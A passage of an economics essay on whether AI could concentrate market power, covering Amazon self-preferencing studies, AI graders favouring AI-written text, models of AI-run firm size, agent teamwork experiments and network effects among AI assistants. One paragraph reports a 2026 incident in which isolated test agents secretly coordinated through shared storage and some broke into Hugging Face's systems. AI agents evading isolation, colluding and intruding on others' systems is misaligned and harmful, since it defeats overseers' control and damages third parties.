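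Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) gave the first formal model of this strategy. In the older theory, predatory pricing, a firm drives out competitors by selling at a loss until they give up. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* explains that raising a rival's costs is a more credible threat because it can be profitable at once, even if the rival stays in business. Most of the theory concerns costs that rise with output, such as wages. Fixed costs like the test programme don't change the cost of making one more latch, but they can determine whether a small firm should make latches at all.

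The tests might also catch dangerous latches, so such cases are hard to judge: the same rule can protect drivers and remove a competitor. A grader with no stake in the latch business would at least have less reason to prefer the more expensive of two equally good tests.

### When the grader also sells

Amazon ranks independent sellers' products, sells its own under brands such as Amazon Basics, and has every seller's sales records. If a small firm tries ten kitchen gadgets and one sells well, Amazon could notice, commission a similar gadget and rank it higher, without having paid for the nine failures. *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* (2023), a reply by the think tank ITIF to the legal scholar Lina Khan's criticism of Amazon, argues that the company's use of data benefits consumers. That could well be true of the shoppers who get a cheaper gadget, but the small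 firm would have less reason to try ten more.

Several economists have tried to measure whether Amazon favours its own products, known as self-preferencing. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record 3,019 searches by 184 frequent shoppers. Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than other products in the same search. They also tended to be cheaper and have more reviews. After the researchers controlled for price, ratings, delivery and relevance, the advantage fell to about four places. By comparison, paying Amazon for a sponsored position was worth between six and seven places.

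Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, found a much larger gap in more than 8 million search listings from 22 of Amazon's national sites. Amazon's products ranked an average of 24 places better than other products with similar prices and ratings. In both studies, a high position might reflect popularity, because the researchers lacked Amazon's data on which products shoppers click on and buy. Amazon says that its ranking does not distinguish between its own products and other sellers'.

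Waldfogel's evidence on timing is harder to explain by popularity. In September 2023 the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which subjected it to a ban on self-preferencing. About two months later, the advantage of Amazon's products fell abruptly from 30 places to 20, while other major brands kept their positions. Shoppers' tastes rarely change that fast, so Amazon had probably been giving its products some help. The European rule may not be the only cause of the drop, because the change also appeared outside Europe and the American government had sued Amazon that same September.

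Whether such help counts as bias depends on what a fair ranking would be. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) propose calling a ranking biased if a different one could have produced a better combined result for shoppers and sellers. Amazon does rather well by a standard that counts only shoppers. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, ran an experiment that used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from some shoppers, who then chose similar products with fewer reviews. They fitted a model to the shoppers' choices and estimated that removing the brands would make consumers 5.5 percent worse off in the short run. Moving the brands down the rankings did not help consumers either, because some of them liked the brands and wanted to find them quickly.

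This is good evidence that Amazon's own brands do little immediate harm to shoppers. (One of the three economists, Fradkin, took a job at Amazon after the study.) It is much weaker evidence about sellers, because the study ran for only eight weeks after an initial shopping task and the model leaves out the entry of new products. Shoppers who could no longer see Amazon's brands didn't spend more time on other shopping sites. They kept choosing from the products Amazon showed them, which is why its ranking matters so much to everyone who sells there.

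### AI systems as graders

An AI grader might favour some suppliers because of how it responds to their writing, even without a commercial reason like the one Amazon has to favour its own products. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI–AI bias* with 109 consumer products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each item, they took a description written by a person and had language models, the systems behind chatbots, write others. They asked models to choose between an item with the human description and the same item with an AI description, showing each pair in both orders. Human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each description.

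| Item, and the model that described it | Models chose the AI description | People chose the AI description |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products, but there is none for films described by GPT-3.5. The human side of the comparison is weak, with only 13 assistants in total and six for each kind of item. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) agree that larger human samples are necessary and suggest that the models may show a halo effect, in which an AI-like style makes the item itself seem better.

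Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* to test whether the models preferred their own writing in particular or AI writing in general. After allowing for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each judge liked AI text, a model chose its own text only about 2 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points. Every model favoured GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them 77 to 95 percent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a business interest in the question, but the calculation uses the original public data. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

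Employers already use language models to screen applicants, so hiring offers a more practical test. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 human-written CVs from before such models were common. They had each model write a new summary for the top of every CV, then asked it to choose between its own summary and the original. After controlling for measurable features of the writing, they found that the larger models preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A model with an 82-point preference chooses its own summary 91 percent of the time and the human one 9 percent.

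Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each time, a model shortlisted four of ten CVs, two for each of five candidates. The versions with the model's own summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The pattern was much weaker when other models had written the competing summaries, and GPT-4o even preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. This fits Żatuchin's finding that models mostly have similar preferences.

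If all applicants use AI, most of this advantage should disappear. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested how much remains. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of the models scored the letters. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates used a small model that runs on a laptop and the 25 weaker ones used a leading commercial model. The choice of model then pushed about 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top half, and random variation in the scores displaced about two more.

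The effect was much smaller when the grader had better evidence. When it saw the CV as well as the letter, the most popular writer's advantage fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. Pagan and colleagues could explain nearly all of the preference by measurable features, especially how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. None of the candidates had applied for these jobs, so the size of the effect in real hiring is uncertain.

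### How work could move to AI suppliers without anyone intending it

Suppose an AI coordinator awards contracts on the basis of written bids. Its owner wants only the best bid each time, but for equally good work the coordinator is 1.5 times as likely to choose a bid written by AI. In the first year, half the bids come from firms run by people, who write their own, and half from firms run by AI, so the AI firms win 60 percent of the contracts. If each group's share of next year's bids equals its share of this year's contracts, the AI firms win 69 percent in the second year and 88 percent in the fifth.

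The people who lose would also find it hard to discover why. Pagan and colleagues note that when software rejects a good applicant early, the employer never interviews them and has no chance to notice the mistake. A buyer that sees only the winning bids has the same problem. After a few years the AI firms would also have longer records of completed work, so even a perfectly fair grader might prefer them.

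People can defend themselves by letting AI write their bids. Laurito and colleagues call the price of this a "gate tax" that people would have to pay to get a fair hearing. It would be a nuisance and would hurt those who can't afford the best models, but people would keep the work. Laurito and colleagues' more speculative scenario, in which AI agents gradually push people out of markets, requires AI suppliers to keep some advantage that people can't rent. None of the experiments shows such an advantage, because they all compare descriptions of the same item or candidate.

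A coordinator that looked for the bias could also reduce it. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a CV, its preference for its own writing fell from 82 to 61 points. When they combined its vote with those of two small models that had little preference for their own writing, the figure fell to 30. Both fixes are cheap, but a coordinator would need a reason to look for the bias, and an owner satisfied with the winning suppliers may not have one.

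### Who would earn the return on checking

When anyone can produce a good application with almost no effort, employers learn less from applications, and reliable checking becomes more valuable. Pagan and colleagues cite research by Galdin and Silbert on the hiring site Freelancer.com, where widespread use of AI made written applications uninformative and employers hired the most able workers 19 percent less often.

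Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this idea. They expect the cost of having AI do a task to keep falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. They expect the cost of verifying the result to fall much more slowly, because verification requires people's time and experience. Firms can therefore produce far more than they can check. The price of work that AI can do falls towards the cost of computing, and income moves to those who can tell whether the work is good.

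Catalini and colleagues argue that the supply of qualified people could even shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates junior jobs trains fewer future experts. Existing experts also turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. Catalini and colleagues consider it risky to use AI to check AI, because the two systems may miss the same errors. The graders' shared taste for AI writing gives this worry some support, since a second company's model might repeat the first one's error. Xu and colleagues' vote suggests that choosing sufficiently different models can help.

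Suppose AI can draft a machine part design for $1, an engineer can check four drafts a day, and each checked design is worth $2,000. The engineer's day then produces about $8,000 of value, and who gets it depends on who is hard to replace. If many firms need checking and few engineers can do it, the engineers can charge most of the $8,000. But if one company owns the records of which earlier parts failed, and any competent engineer can check designs with those records, the engineers are replaceable and the company has the stronger bargaining position.

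Catalini and colleagues expect the returns to go to owners of reliable data about real outcomes, to systems that prove where a piece of work came from, and to firms that accept liability when the work fails. A coordinator would be well placed to collect this data, because every part it accepts and every complaint it receives adds to its records. Those records improve its next judgement and attract more customers. Accepting liability would favour firms with enough capital to pay large claims.

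Grading could plausibly lead to concentrated power in this way, but Catalini and colleagues offer a theory and don't measure how fast the cost of checking falls. Their conclusion is also weaker where checking is easy. They note that AI first became popular for tasks such as chat, images and short pieces of code, whose results people can check in seconds. Scarcity alone also doesn't concentrate power. For example, a shortage of surgeons raises the price of surgery but doesn't give any one surgeon control of medicine.

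### Whether open standards would solve the problem

If anyone can read the specification and the test, a new supplier knows what to make and buyers can compare it with established suppliers. Open standards would therefore remove much of the coordinator's power over its suppliers. Rival graders could also apply the same test and compete on price. Catalini and colleagues similarly ask governments to treat verification systems and reliable data as public goods.

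This is a strong objection for certification. Lizzeri's monopolist profits because buyers have no other way to learn about quality, and a label with exact results, like EnergyGuide, gives them one. But a published standard can still be expensive to meet. The latch maker in the earlier example would have gone out of business even after reading the whole test programme. Someone also has to decide whether a particular latch passes, and a public rule is of limited use if only one grader's verdict counts or only that grader has the failure records.

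A standard that makes suppliers easy to compare helps a latch maker only if it has several carmakers to sell to. If there is just one, the standard mostly helps that carmaker find another supplier.

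## How large one AI-run organisation could grow

The larger each customer can grow, the fewer customers a supplier may have to choose between. The argument's third premise, that there will be few coordinators, could come true simply because AI removes whatever now stops a company from expanding. Economists usually attribute that limit to the difficulty of managing many people and of getting local knowledge to head office. AI could plausibly reduce both difficulties, though so far there is better evidence that it can move knowledge than that it can manage large organisations.

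### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could simply trade. A carmaker that hired a welder each morning at that day's rate would have to find the welder, agree terms and enforce them every day. Employing a welder who follows instructions saves most of that trouble. In Coase's theory, a firm takes on a task when managing it in-house is cheaper than paying an outsider to do it, and stops growing when one more task would cost as much to manage as to buy.

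Management gets harder as a firm grows. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which presents a model of AI-run firms from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a software team. Two people working side by side can keep the whole design in mind and fix mismatches immediately. Twenty people in several subteams spend more time in meetings and lose details whenever work changes hands, and each subteam starts to pursue its own goals.

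AI could also find suppliers and settle contracts at almost no cost. Firms would then buy more from outside, do less themselves and shrink. Some economists call the extreme case a "Coasean singularity". Li and Zhao (2026), in *Structural Dissolution*, go further and expect the boundary between firms and markets to disappear, but their working paper offers no measurements. AI would make firms larger only if it cut the cost of managing by more than it cut the cost of trading.

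The objection about knowledge comes from Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues that no planning board could ever have the information needed to direct a whole economy. Hayek was answering the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who believed that a board with enough information could do this by setting prices and production targets. A shipper knows which lorries are about to travel half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what is left in the back room. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words or goes out of date before it reaches the centre, so the people who have it should make the decisions. Head offices face the same problem on a smaller scale.

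### Workers who all want the same thing

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) would remove most of the cost of managing a large organisation. Many companies already have good reasons to merge. They could share fixed costs, and a coal mine and a power plant under one owner would charge one margin instead of two. Dai argued that companies stop merging because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people.

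Dai blamed most of these costs on conflicting goals. A sales manager who wants a bigger budget exaggerates next year's demand, so the company pays someone to check the forecast. If all the workers were copies of one AI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, they could trust each other's answers. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not run the entire economy. A commenter noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already suggested in *Superintelligence* that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts could avoid much of the inefficiency of human organisations.

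The AI researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling given its assumptions but raised a different problem in the comments. In Shah's experience, large companies had trouble because their plans were too big and complicated for anyone to understand easily, and seldom because people wanted the wrong thing. Loyal workers would also struggle to understand such plans.

Dai answered that a company of loyal workers could split into divisions, each run much like a separate firm, with a chief executive who intervened only when the divisions could gain by acting together. Shah worried that each division would then become a monopoly in its field, so the company would have nobody to replace that division with. Dai thought separate accounts would show which divisions were failing.

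Accounts are a weaker check than this suggests. If a division sells only to other divisions, its profit depends on internal prices, and there is no outside market price to check them against. An organisation that had absorbed all its rivals would also have no competitor to compare itself with, so it would find it hard to tell how badly it was doing. GM would have had the same problem without Toyota.

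Shah came to think that conflicting goals cause most of the cost. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Both agreed that the argument is weaker if the economy runs on many specialised AI services, since these would probably have conflicting goals. Dai also pointed out that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and that this expectation was also based on theory.

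### When head office should own everything

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turn Hayek's objection into a model of who should own what. For example, a chain might have a head office and two cafés, each with its own manager. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, which no contract can specify in advance. Head office can also invest in the business. Afterwards, all three divide the earnings according to the Shapley value, which gives each the average of what they add across all the orders in which the three could join. The managers can't do business together without head office.

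Suppose that a little more effort by one manager is worth v when that manager and head office run a single café together. Two numbers then decide who should own the cafés:

- α, the local autonomy, is the fraction of v that the manager could earn alone with the café.
- λ, the coordination multiplier, is how many times more valuable the effort becomes when head office controls both cafés.

The three parties can join in six orders. In three of them the manager joins before head office and so adds only what one person can earn alone: αv for a manager who owns the café, and nothing for one who doesn't. In one order the manager joins just after head office and before the other manager. The effort then adds v if the managers own the cafés, and λv if head office owns both. In the remaining two orders the manager joins last, and ownership makes no difference because everyone is already there. The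 manager therefore has a stronger reason to make an effort under central ownership when

$$\frac{\lambda v}{6} > \frac{v}{6} + \frac{\alpha v}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

Head office always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership produces more in total. The threshold for λ is 1.6 if managers could earn 20 percent of v on their own, and 2.5 if they could earn half. Extra investment by head office can make central ownership worthwhile even below the threshold.

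Hayek's case arises when a café is useless without its manager's knowledge and that knowledge can't be transferred. If head office owns two cafés and one manager leaves, it can run only the other café, so it gains nothing from owning both. Its ownership also gives the managers weaker incentives than if they owned the cafés themselves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that the managers should own the cafés in this case.

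AI changes the result if it can record what the managers know. A shopkeeper may remember that a customer likes peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now find such patterns in its sales data. Once the knowledge can be transferred with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

Even with all the knowledge, a head office may not be able to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N similar units, of which head office can process only K at a time. Central ownership is then better if

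$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With α at 0.2, the thresholds are:

| Units in the organisation (N) | Units head office can process (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.04 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.20 |

A head office that can handle ten cafés would need an enormous gain from coordination to justify owning a hundred. But if its capacity grows with the chain, the required gain hardly changes, and the model puts no limit on the chain's size. This depends on the generous assumption that head office gets the same λ from combining two cafés as from combining a hundred, and that no additional café makes the others harder to run. The model therefore leaves out the rising management costs in Coase's question.

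The model is also about ownership, and a coordinator may not need to own anything. In the model, all the parties work together under either ownership arrangement, and ownership only affects how they bargain and how hard they try. Toyota coordinates thousands of firms it doesn't own. More central control inside each company also doesn't necessarily mean fewer companies. If ten rival café chains all take decisions away from their managers, there are still ten chains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, but their formulas describe one organisation at a time.

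They also note that knowledge can move in the other direction, from chains to independent businesses. If software could give an independent café a chain's expertise in purchasing and pricing, the café would have less reason to join a chain. They still expect centralisation wherever the units depend heavily on each other.

### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that work against centralisation. Some knowledge may resist recording, such as what a nurse notices in a patient's face, and AI systems trained on past data handle rare cases less well than common ones. They expect people's advantage in these areas to shrink as AI improves. Distance is a more lasting obstacle because signals take time to travel. A radio signal can take about 20 minutes each way between Earth and Mars, so a rover there has to make some of its own decisions. Trading software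 sits close to the exchange because milliseconds matter. Even AI systems can't write contracts that cover every eventuality, so a local system may need the authority to act when something unexpected happens.

Law and preference can also keep decisions local. Governments may require a licensed doctor or pilot to make certain decisions, and people may want a human judge even if software gives more consistent sentences. This could keep many decisions local without limiting the size of companies, since one airline could own all the planes and still have a human pilot in every cockpit.

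### Cookies, Walmart and the decline of the small shop

Retail head offices could centralise even routine shop decisions with much older technology. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, call in more staff and hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said its co-founder, Debbi Fields.

Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987, a private satellite network sent each shop's sales to the head office in Bentonville, Arkansas, as they happened. By 1991, Walmart had a system that generated restocking orders for every shop and shared sales data with suppliers. Managers at head office decided what each shop would stock and negotiated directly with manufacturers. This meant a supplier had to persuade a single buyer, when it might once have persuaded many shop managers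 one by one.

American retailers with fewer than 100 employees lost market share over the same period, falling from more than half of retail spending in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017, according to figures that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for independent business. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent.

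This fits their theory, but motorways and cheap imports also favoured big chains. National figures can also exaggerate how much choice shoppers have lost. Smith and Ocampo, whom Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, found that most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas. A chain that opens in another town raises the national figure even if that town now has one more shop. Manufacturers that sell nationwide don't gain from this added local choice, because they deal with the same few head offices everywhere.

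### Skill, coordination and the size of a firm

Imas and colleagues build the rising cost of management into their model by separating two abilities. Competence is how good workers are at their tasks, and coordination is how well they work together. In their main example, a firm with m workers, each of whom may be a person or a copy of an AI system, has an output per worker of

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{\varphi m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{y} \times \frac{1}{1+m}.$$

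L is the firm's competence. The next factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The factor with y is the gain from workers building on their colleagues' work, where y is the firm's average coordination ability. The last factor is the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues.

As long as y is below 1, output per worker rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at

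$$m^{*} = \frac{\varphi}{1-y} - 1.$$

Imas and colleagues set φ to 1.75. The best firm size is then 6 workers when y is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. Competence (L) doesn't affect the best size, because doubling it doubles the output of a firm of any size. In their example, AI that coordinates about as well as the average person works best in firms of about seven copies, even after it becomes better than every human at every task.

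A team of people with different strengths can also beat an AI that outperforms each of them individually. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer with the opposite scores, each have a competence of only 1.8 alone, because in the model a weak skill pulls down the overall score. A team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 on both tasks would be more competent than either person but less competent than the team.

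The result changes once y passes 1, because a larger firm then always produces more per worker. In a large enough market, nearly all production moves to one giant AI firm, even if the advantage at any one size is small. With y at 1.05, a firm with a thousand times as many AI copies as its rival produces about 41 percent more per copy, so its unit costs are 29 percent lower. With y at 0.95, the larger firm would produce 29 percent less per copy. A modest improvement in coordination could therefore replace many medium-sized firms with one giant, even if tests of individual skill showed no change.

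Demand still limits the giant firm's size. In the example, human firms can survive alongside AI firms in a small market with few buyers. If coordination keeps improving beyond 1, the giant firm may also need fewer AI copies to supply nearly the whole market.

This model assumes that every firm breaks even, even one with no competitors, because an outsider can offer to replace the entire industry at full scale. It therefore predicts concentration without market power, so the HHI could approach 10,000 while customers pay less than before. The model also assumes that anyone can rent identical AI copies at a fixed price.

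A challenger would probably have to start small. In the example with y at 1.05, a newcomer with a thousandth of the giant's AI copies would have unit costs 41 percent higher. The giant could raise its price by up to about 40 percent before the newcomer could make a profit. The giant's market power would depend on how quickly rivals could reach its size, which the model can't show. However much market power it had, it would have economic power, because one organisation would decide how to make most of what the market bought.

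Imas and colleagues call their results scenarios, not forecasts. They expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single firm from taking over in practice. They also leave open whether AI will ever cross the threshold.

### How well AI agents work together

Most measurements put today's AI agents well below it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because agents misunderstood each other, lost information when they passed on work or didn't check results properly. How well teams perform depends heavily on the task. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports that teams did 81 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents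 can examine revenue and costs separately, but 70 percent worse at planning in which each step depends on the one before.

Teams also use more computing power, so a fair comparison gives the single agent as much as the whole team. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes such a test on two sets of reasoning problems. The single agent almost always matched or beat the teams, but it could struggle when a task was so long that it lost track of the relevant information. The test used Gemini 2.5 and other models of its generation, which newer models have long surpassed.

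The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that multiplying the number of agents by ten achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as much text to work through a problem (Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). Imas and colleagues take this to mean that y is between 0.48 and 0.68. Their formula would then give a best size of only two to four copies, although it uses an illustrative value of φ, which nobody has measured for AI.

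More recent experiments show gains from much larger groups. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to recreate existing software. On one program, a single agent's version passed 34 percent of the tests, 128 agents reached 51 percent and 1,024 agents reached 55 percent. Hundreds of agents could work together, but the eightfold increase from 128 agents added only four percentage points.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) divided 100 agents into teams of different sizes and got the best results from several medium-sized teams, ahead of both 100 agents each working alone and one team of 100. If companies worked the same way, AI would favour moderately large organisations over a single very large one.

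Agents can also learn to cooperate. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026) regards organising work as one more thing AI can learn. He had expected people to have to design organisations of agents carefully, much as they design companies, but now considers that prediction wrong. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for his current view in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a model to work as an organisation in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. All the agents were copies of the same model and received the same reward for the group's result, which is close to the condition in Dai's argument.

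With eight specialists, the trained model's score on a test of mathematical proofs rose from 24 to 39 percent. When two other models worked in the same kind of organisation without this training, their scores fell on 12 of 16 tests. But organisations did not help the trained model with coding, and a single agent with as much computing power achieved about four fifths of the overall gain. The organisation's main advantage was speed, because it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

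Communication remained a burden even though all the agents shared a goal. During training, they increasingly organised themselves into hierarchies to reduce that burden. In software projects, the share of hires in lead roles rose from about 1 to 11 percent. At least for groups of up to nine agents, the experiment supports Shah's objection to Dai that a complicated plan is hard to communicate even to loyal workers.

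Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents working together solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Their combined working time was about 880,000 hours, or roughly a century. If Ord's estimates hold for so many agents, which is uncertain, the group worked between 83 and 525 times as fast as one agent, which would have needed between ten months and five years.

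Speed could therefore make a huge organisation worthwhile even if most of its agents add little. A carmaker might pay for 10,000 agents if they could design a new model in a week, even though a team of four would do the work more cheaply. The best-size formula leaves out the value of speed, and Imas and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, Ord's estimate probably understates what teams of agents are worth.

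Success at mathematics may not carry over to running a company. Software can check a proof, so an agent can build on a colleague's result without trusting the colleague, but a purchasing department has no such test for whether a new supplier will still be reliable in three years. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam doubts that large groups of agents will greatly increase what AI can do. Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to cooperation between agents and the rest to what single agents can do over long periods.

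An incident in July 2026 also casts doubt on Dai's assumption of loyal workers. During a security test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged some 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how the test would grade them. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents could evidently coordinate in large numbers, but they didn't do so for their owner's purposes. A company of such agents would still have to pay for monitoring, a cost Dai expected to disappear.

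### What has happened to firms that adopted IT and AI

Earlier information technology has a longer record. Since the late 1990s, the four largest firms' share of sales in American industries has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points on average, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. They cite Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang (2023), who found that firms that invested more in IT grew larger and their industries became more concentrated. These firms grew mainly in sales and much less in number of employees.

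The link between IT and growth doesn't prove that IT caused the growth, because firms that expect to grow may also buy more computers. The economist James Bessen found that large investments in software came before gains in market share, which makes it less likely that expected growth led to the spending but doesn't rule it out. Good management might also explain both the better software and the extra customers. A rise of 5 to 8 points over about two decades is also far from one firm running an industry.

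The early evidence on AI points towards companies with fewer people. Imas and colleagues cite research in which startups built around AI had flatter hierarchies and employed 25 percent fewer people than other startups of the same age. The founders of such companies may differ from other founders, so AI might not explain the whole gap. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect smaller teams, which is that when each person directs more AI work, each additional person also creates more work for the others to integrate. In the paper's example, the best team size falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with very capable agents.

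A firm could have a smaller workforce without having a smaller share of the economy. IT already allowed firms to increase sales without hiring in proportion, and a coordinator can leave most production to its suppliers. Imas and colleagues therefore recommend measuring firms by the AI agents they run as well as the people they employ. A company with 20 employees and 5,000 agents would look tiny in employment statistics, even if it placed most of the orders in its industry.

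## Whether users and suppliers would gather around one AI agent or marketplace

A coordinator can also grow because of who else uses it, even if it is no better run than its rivals. Buyers prefer marketplaces with many sellers, and their presence attracts more sellers. If AI agents start doing people's shopping and companies' purchasing, the same effect could lead everyone to use the same agent. Premise 3 would then be true whether or not AI makes large organisations easier to manage.

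A network effect is the benefit that users of a product get from its other users. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro gave an early model of it in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). In the model, people choose a network partly by how large they expect it to become, so a product can win simply because everyone expects it to. Katz and Shapiro also found that a firm with a large network tends to oppose making its product compatible with those of smaller rivals, even when compatibility would benefit the public.

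*Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, 2003) studies platforms that need two groups of users. A payment card is useless to shoppers unless shops accept it, and shops have no reason to accept a card that nobody carries. The platform has to decide how much to charge in total and how to divide that charge between the two groups. Many card companies, for example, charge the shop for each sale and give the shopper a reward.

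### How 60 percent of buyers can become all of them

Suppose 600 buyers use marketplace A and 400 use marketplace B. A seller makes $1 from every buyer it can reach, and listing its goods on a marketplace costs it $100. If each seller can use only one marketplace, perhaps because its contract is exclusive, it makes $500 at A or $300 at B. Every seller picks A, and B's buyers follow because B has no sellers left. This is called tipping, and it can happen even if A is no cheaper or better than B. If B had started with 600 buyers and A with 400, all the sellers and buyers would have ended up at B.

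Now suppose sellers can use both marketplaces, which economists call multi-homing. A seller on A earns another $300 by joining B, so every seller lists on both. Buyers find the same goods on either marketplace, and the 60–40 split can last.

Multi-homing helps a newcomer less. A third marketplace with 50 buyers would bring a seller only $50, but listing there would cost $100. If software cut the listing cost to $10, the same marketplace would attract every seller. Cheaper listing is one of the clearest ways AI could work against tipping.

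Competition among sellers can also prevent the market from tipping. Suppose instead that each buyer spends $100 and the sellers on a marketplace share its sales equally. If A has 600 buyers and 60 sellers, and B has 400 buyers and 40 sellers, each seller takes in $1,000. A seller that moved from B to A would take in about $984, because 61 sellers would then share A's sales. The market then tips to A only if buyers value A's wider choice enough to move there first.

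### Whether AI assistants have started to tip

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), a July opinion from the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. The authority took the figure from Sensor Tower, which tracks app and website use. Nolan (2026), in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*, breaks it down into 46.4 percent for OpenAI's ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Google's Gemini and about 10.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude. These three shares alone produce an HHI of about 3,030, far above the American threshold of 1,800.

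The shares measure "true audience", which Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* defines as the number of different people who use a brand's app or website, with each person counted once per brand. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts towards both, so the 84 percent doesn't show how many people rely on a single assistant. It also doesn't measure purchases or the work that companies hand to agents. The top three assistant apps by time spent in early 2026 were ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, which together accounted for nearly 90 percent of that time, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026).

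In a market that tips, the leader's share should grow, but ChatGPT's has shrunk. Fortune (2026) reported data from another tracking company, Apptopia, in which ChatGPT's share of assistant apps fell from 69.1 percent to 45.3 percent in the year to January 2026. Gemini's share rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent, and Elon Musk's Grok rose from 1.6 to 15.2 percent. Users can also leave quickly. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that in March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, users uninstalled ChatGPT at up to three times the usual rate, and many of them appeared to switch to Claude.

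This is good evidence that chat assistants have not tipped towards one company, but it may be weak evidence about agents that buy things. The Autorité de la concurrence found no direct network effects among assistants, since one person gains nothing immediately when another starts using ChatGPT. But it did find indirect effects, because a large audience attracts advertisers and software developers, whose money and services can make the assistant more attractive to its users. These effects should strengthen as more shops sell through agents. In July 2026 agents could recommend products to French shoppers but couldn't yet complete a purchase, and the authority thought no company had a dominant position in this trade.

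Direct network effects could still emerge between agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that an agent might work better with others of the same type, though they don't measure this effect. If two agents of the same make could settle a contract in an hour, but agents of different makes needed a day, a carmaker's suppliers would have a reason to use the same make as the carmaker.

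### Agents that compete for people and charge the shops

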